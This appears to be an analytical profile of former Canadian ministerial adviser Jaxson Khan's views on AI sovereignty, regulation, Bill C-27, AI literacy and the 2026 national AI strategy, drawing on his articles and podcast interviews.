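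In *Sovereign by Design*, Khan and Jancik want to keep support for Canadian firms separate from sovereignty, because mixing them up hides the real choices. That is a little inconsistent with Mullin and Khan's position, as reported by Digital Journal, that the government should buy from Canadian providers partly to help them grow. Both policies could be sensible, but buying from Canadian providers for that reason is industrial policy as well as protection against coercion.

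Khan returned to the subject in *Canada shouldn't try to build everything it needs for the AI era*, which Policy Options published on 20 August 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney had just announced a national AI strategy that took its order of preference from defence: build in Canada first, then work with allies, and buy from abroad only as a last resort. Khan agreed with this order for data centres, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold an estimated 85% of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66% worldwide.

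For chips, models and applications, Khan wanted to reverse the order. He argued that AI models improve faster than governments can buy them, and that insisting on Canadian ones could slow adoption while Carney was aiming for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. In his view, Canada should build its own only where its firms have a lasting advantage or the data is especially sensitive. He still thought Ottawa would be wise to keep backing Cohere.

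The main objection comes from his own earlier report, in which he and Mullin warned that once an organisation builds its work around one supplier's platform, leaving becomes expensive. Buying the best foreign model today could create that dependence. Khan's partial answer is to sort data by sensitivity and make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. He also wants the government to define "sovereign capability", review large AI purchases and publish its reasons, which would at least make it easier to see when a department was taking on a dependency it might regret.

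### Rules for former advisers

Two federal laws restrict what Khan may do after working for a minister. One of them, the Lobbying Act, bars former ministerial staff from most paid lobbying of the federal government for five years, unless the Commissioner of Lobbying grants an exemption. Khan's ban lasts until sometime between May and October 2029. It covers being paid by a client to contact federal officials about laws, policies, grants or contracts. It doesn't stop him from advising a company about policy, and writing an article about what the government should do isn't ordinarily lobbying.

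The Conflict of Interest Act also imposed a one-year waiting period, which ended for Khan between May and October 2025. During that year, former advisers may not take a job with an organisation, join its board, or approach a department on someone else's behalf if they had direct and significant official dealings with that organisation or department in their last year in office. Former advisers may never give clients advice based on government information that isn't public, or act for someone else in a specific negotiation or case that involves the government and that they worked on while in office.

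There is no sign that Khan has broken any of these rules. He advises companies and governments on AI while publishing proposals about what AI the government should buy and from whom. Many policy fellows do similar work, but without a list of Aperture AI's clients, readers can't tell whether a proposal would benefit a client. The Munk School's page for the March event, *Canada and AI Sovereignty* (2026), mentions the consultancy. The author's note under his August article in Policy Options gives only his university positions.

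## What he has said about AI policy in interviews

Khan has given at least five podcast interviews on AI policy since leaving government. *Future in Sound* released its interview with him on 8 October 2024, and he spoke to *Poets & Thinkers* around the start of July 2025. He appeared on the podcast of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, on 8 February 2026, and on Law Bytes' *Jaxson Khan With an Insider Perspective on AI Policy Development in Canada* (2026) on 23 February. Signal49 Research's *Building Canada's AI Advantage*, an episode of a podcast about skills and work, came out in July 2026 or later. We can learn least about his views from the two February interviews, because the available records of those interviews are mostly in the hosts' words.

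### Risk

The host of Future in Sound asked Khan where he stood between moving fast with AI and proceeding with caution. Khan said he was "a little hesitant" to call himself an accelerationist or a decelerationist, the usual terms for people who want to speed AI up or slow it down. As an adviser, he had met leading AI researchers, heads of chip companies, executives who feared for their industries, and others who thought any regulation would be the worst thing for society. He said he tried to think about the average person, who probably cares most about their children and their job.

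That answer was diplomatic, and Khan worried aloud that it might sound like platitudes. He was clearer once the conversation turned to business. He said he usually thought more about practical risks than catastrophic ones. His examples were artists angry at how a company had used AI, and chatbots that gave refunds or annoyed customers who had thought they were talking to a person.

Nine months later, Khan put more weight on the risk of catastrophe. The Poets & Thinkers host brought up "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, which argues that AI will spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Khan agreed for most of AI, but he thought policymakers should take seriously "even the remote possibility" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or of unforeseen uses that cause mass harm. He still believed that the vast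 majority of uses people will encounter are not necessarily harmful.

These views are consistent if the danger comes mainly from a few very powerful systems, and he wanted governments to focus on those. He supported publicly funded AI safety institutes and testing the most powerful models before release, and he thought the top companies had been willing to take part. He didn't say what should happen if a company refused.

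By mid-2026 he was also worried about Canada losing access to frontier models, the most capable ones, and told Signal49 Research that a trade threat could cut the country off. Anthropic had let selected organisations use its Mythos model early so that they could fix their security before attackers had a similar tool. Another guest on the episode, Aaron Rodericks of the social network Bluesky, doubted that Canada's government or banks were among them.

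### Regulation

In 2024 Khan compared the American and European approaches to governing AI. The United States had an executive order from President Biden and voluntary commitments on security and safety testing from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union had its AI Act, a detailed law that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. Khan liked the flexibility of the American commitments and thought the US government's influence gave them force. He also described critics' concerns that there was no clear penalty for breaking the commitments and that safety testing might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He said he was "fascinated by both models" and that Canada had tried to combine them with its voluntary code and its AI bill.

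President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That summer, Khan told Poets & Thinkers that serious regulation was probably "a long time coming", because the US and China had both pulled back. He expected lighter rules aimed at particular harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent or the copying of performers' voices, and thought that might be a good thing.

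So far this forecast looks fairly accurate for Canada. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, had warned that the government may have "over-indexed" on AI regulation, according to Law Bytes' *Mark Surman on Why Canada's AI Strategy Should Prioritize Public AI Models* (2025). *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the national AI strategy of 4 June 2026, *AI for All*, proposed no new rules for how companies use AI. The strategy instead promised privacy and online safety laws. By July the government was working on separate laws covering privacy, deepfakes, social media and online surveillance, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon.

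Each of those deals with a particular problem, as Khan expected, but not all of them are light. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that one bill would require social media platforms to ban children under 16.

### Why Bill C-27 failed

While the bill was before Parliament, Khan said it had been useful even if it never passed, because it had drawn out the views of industry and civil society. After it died he was more critical, mainly of how much it combined. He told Poets & Thinkers that putting privacy and AI in a three-part bill was "maybe too big, too unwieldy" for members of Parliament to get through in a reasonable time. He would rather have passed one large measure than tried to do everything at once, though he didn't want to split the subject into tiny pieces either.

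This has some merit. Governments had been trying for years to modernise the privacy law, which dates from 2000, and now a dispute over AI could delay that too. But Parliament had the bill for two and a half years. It took ten months to pass second reading, and the government controls most of the House's timetable. Without a majority, though, the government couldn't push the bill through committee alone.

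Critics of the AI part instead blamed the government for writing it badly. They complained that the government had not consulted the public on the AI law before tabling it, and that the text was too vague to judge. Champagne partly conceded the second point with his later amendments, which meant the committee was studying a bill that he was rewriting. His office and department held hundreds of meetings, but these came after the bill was tabled, so they couldn't resolve the first complaint.

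Both explanations could be true, since a vague bill also takes longer to study. If the bill was too big, the government can split it. But if it failed because officials drafted it without asking the public, two smaller bills drafted the same way could fail too. Khan's explanation is easier for a former adviser to accept, though he did blame the government's choices rather than the opposition.

The government has since taken the course he recommended. On 15 June 2026 it tabled a private-sector privacy bill, Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, without pairing it with a general AI law. Solomon's doubts about AI regulation would explain that choice just as well as any lesson from C-27. Handling privacy separately hasn't made it simple, either. Geist (2026), a law professor, still called C-36 "a big bill" on his blog (*Archive for June 15th, 2026*), and objected that it would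 take private-sector privacy away from the Privacy Commissioner and give it to an overloaded new commission.

Khan hasn't commented on C-36 in these interviews, but he had told Poets & Thinkers what he wanted from a new privacy law. He called it a "travesty" that the current one is older than the iPhone. He also disliked the European approach, in which people click through cookie banners without learning anything. He wanted "meaningful consent" focused on uses of data that could change someone's life, such as an AI system deciding on a loan or influencing their medical care. He also wanted exemptions for socially beneficial uses and real penalties for serious breaches. One difficulty with relying on consent is that a person who needs the loan may not feel free to refuse.

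### AI literacy

The Poets & Thinkers host asked which of today's decisions people would regret in 10, 25 or 50 years. Khan thought they would regret not investing heavily in AI literacy early on, but wouldn't regret having held back from severe regulation. He believed education would help with the fear and mistrust that keep people from using AI well, and would make them better at checking whether a picture or a claim is fake.

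He supported this by saying that fewer than 25% of Canadians have any AI training, "formal or informal". He credited the figure to what was presumably the RBC paper and didn't name the survey behind it. It most likely comes from a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 24% of Canadian respondents said they had received AI training, compared with 39% across all 47 countries. The podcast's host changed the claim to "formal AI education", which is much narrower. Even the broader version depends on what people count as training, since someone who has taught themselves to use ChatGPT might well answer no.

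It is less clear that education would produce trust. On the Signal49 Research podcast, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, cited the same KPMG study, in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI and 75% expected the government to regulate it. Many of them apparently want rules, which a course on AI won't provide. A course might even make some people more suspicious, with good reason.

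Khan had made a similar point in October 2024, when he told Future in Sound about Pew Research Center polling which suggested that most Americans wouldn't trust AI without some rules on its use. He said rules "would certainly help". By the following summer he was presenting education as the main way to build public trust in AI. This is the clearest change in his views between the two interviews. The death of C-27 in between may have contributed to it, but he didn't say so.

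Ottawa has started to spend money on AI literacy. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that Solomon launched a $13 million National AI Literacy Initiative in September 2026, with free courses for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. That is about $12 a person if it reaches all of them. The plans include other money for literacy, since *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Global Government Forum, 2026) lists it among the aims of the strategy's more than C$2 billion in spending. Still, the initiative is much smaller than the $2 billion compute programme, and its courses leave out most working adults, who are neither students nor teachers.

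### Three kinds of sovereignty

Khan told Poets & Thinkers that he thought about sovereignty in three areas: technology and intellectual property, data and compute, and culture.

He accepted that Canada would never own all the intellectual property in AI, but thought it could own a piece that everyone else needs, as ASML does with its chip-making machines. He suggested specialised chips for running AI models, or optical connectors, but said that someone more technical would have to work out which. Canada has long sold raw materials to the United States, and he thought it would have more bargaining power in a trade war if it also supplied something that American industry couldn't easily replace. However, ASML took decades to reach that position, and he had no Canadian equivalent in mind.

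Khan said complete data sovereignty would be "highly expensive" and that the government would never have enough capital to replace Amazon, Microsoft or Google. He wanted only a "base amount" of sovereign compute for sensitive government work, startups and researchers, and would also welcome the American companies' data centres. The episode description credits him with arguing that AI infrastructure should be treated like a public utility, but in the transcript the host makes that comparison.

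He didn't say how large the base should be. Enough computing for sensitive government files would cost much less than enough for every startup and researcher who wants it below the market price. He said the first job on data sovereignty was to pass a modern privacy law, before building data centres.

Khan worried that AI models learn mostly from American material and will dilute Canadian culture. He wanted developers to have data sets of English Canadian and Quebec content for training, and Indigenous and Inuit communities to own and control their data. These aims can conflict, because control includes the right to keep material out of a model. Canadian creators are also concerned about control of their material. People who answered the government's 2025 consultation asked for opt-in consent and fair compensation, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public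 consultation*.

By 2026, Khan had changed his definition of sovereignty. On the Signal49 Research podcast, he defined it as freedom from coercion, as *Sovereign by Design* does, and spent most of his time on foreign ownership of the cloud. By then he treated culture as a question of who controls the algorithms that shape public debate, and gave the example that a Chinese model might refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

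He had also come to put more weight on industry. BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report* includes a pull quote attributed to him, which says in effect that regulation won't matter much if Canada fails to shore up its industries now, because the country won't have control. This is a different emphasis from 2025, when he put a new law first, though a pull quote can leave out qualifications.

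He has consistently accepted the big cloud companies. In 2026 he pointed to arrangements in France and Germany in which a locally owned company provides Microsoft's technology. The customer gets a good product, and the country has more legal control over the firm that supplies it. The arrangement still depends on Microsoft supplying the technology, so it offers less protection to a country worried about being cut off.

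### The 2025 consultation and the 2026 strategy

Solomon's department held a public consultation on a new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,000 people took part, according to the Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, and a 28-member task force produced 32 reports. Khan reviewed the task force's work when the government released it in February. In a LinkedIn post that BetaKit quoted, he wrote that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not." Some members wanted to pick winning companies and others to build up the whole sector, and they differed over whether to move fast or take time to build trust. He thought these were "genuinely different theories" of how Canada should position itself.

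Others who studied the reports agreed with him. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* found a shared view that Canada leads in research, lags in turning it into products and is short of compute and capital. The article, which calls the diagnosis "remarkably consistent", appeared two days after BetaKit quoted Khan's post, so his reading may have influenced it. *AI Task Force Common Themes Synthesis* (2026), a document on Geist's website, describes the same split over national champions and adds that many reports avoid choosing a side.

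The agreement may partly reflect who was on the task force. An open letter complained about the number of industry members and the short deadline, and some of its signatories later organised a "People's Consultation on AI", according to Attard-Frost's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Public submissions raised worries about privacy, jobs, the environment and premature deployment. Khan was commenting on the task force, so his remark is little evidence of what the public wanted.

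The government used four AI models, including one from Cohere, to sort the public's responses into themes. It said that people had checked the results at several stages, but it didn't publish its prompts or say how many respondents held each view. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa wrote that this disclosure was important because officials had very likely used such tools before without saying so. She also reported that Geist had run the task force reports through two AI models and got results that differed from the department's. He suspected the government of softening its version.

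In 2025, Khan told Poets & Thinkers that government should adopt AI much faster and that the public should forgive it for mistakes. The consultation later tested this position. It is reasonable if people can see the mistakes, but in the consultation they couldn't easily tell whether there were any.

His comments on the strategy were mild. He told Signal49 Research that the strategy's goal of creating AI-related opportunities was good, but doubted that government alone would do enough for people who lose their jobs. He wanted a national data system to predict which jobs were at risk, so that workers could get help with retraining early. He said it "sounds like" the strategy would address some of this, which suggests that he was speaking around the time of its release and hadn't yet studied it closely. He was more critical in his August article in Policy Options, which argued for buying more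 AI from abroad than the strategy preferred.

He was blunter about Canadian business culture, saying that Canadians avoid risk and hesitate to buy Canadian technology, and that new incentives won't work unless that changes. He also complained that Canada subsidises startups that then leave or get bought, and suggested putting conditions on large grants to keep companies in the country. In 2025 he had talked mostly about getting young companies the computing they needed, but a year later he was asking what Canada would get in return for its subsidies.

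Other critics objected to the strategy's overall direction. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital rights, called it "a few notches above a coercive vision board", according to Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). She argued that it paid little attention to regulation or human rights and left individuals to protect themselves. Khan's case for AI literacy is open to some of the same criticism, because it also relies on individuals to spot deepfakes.
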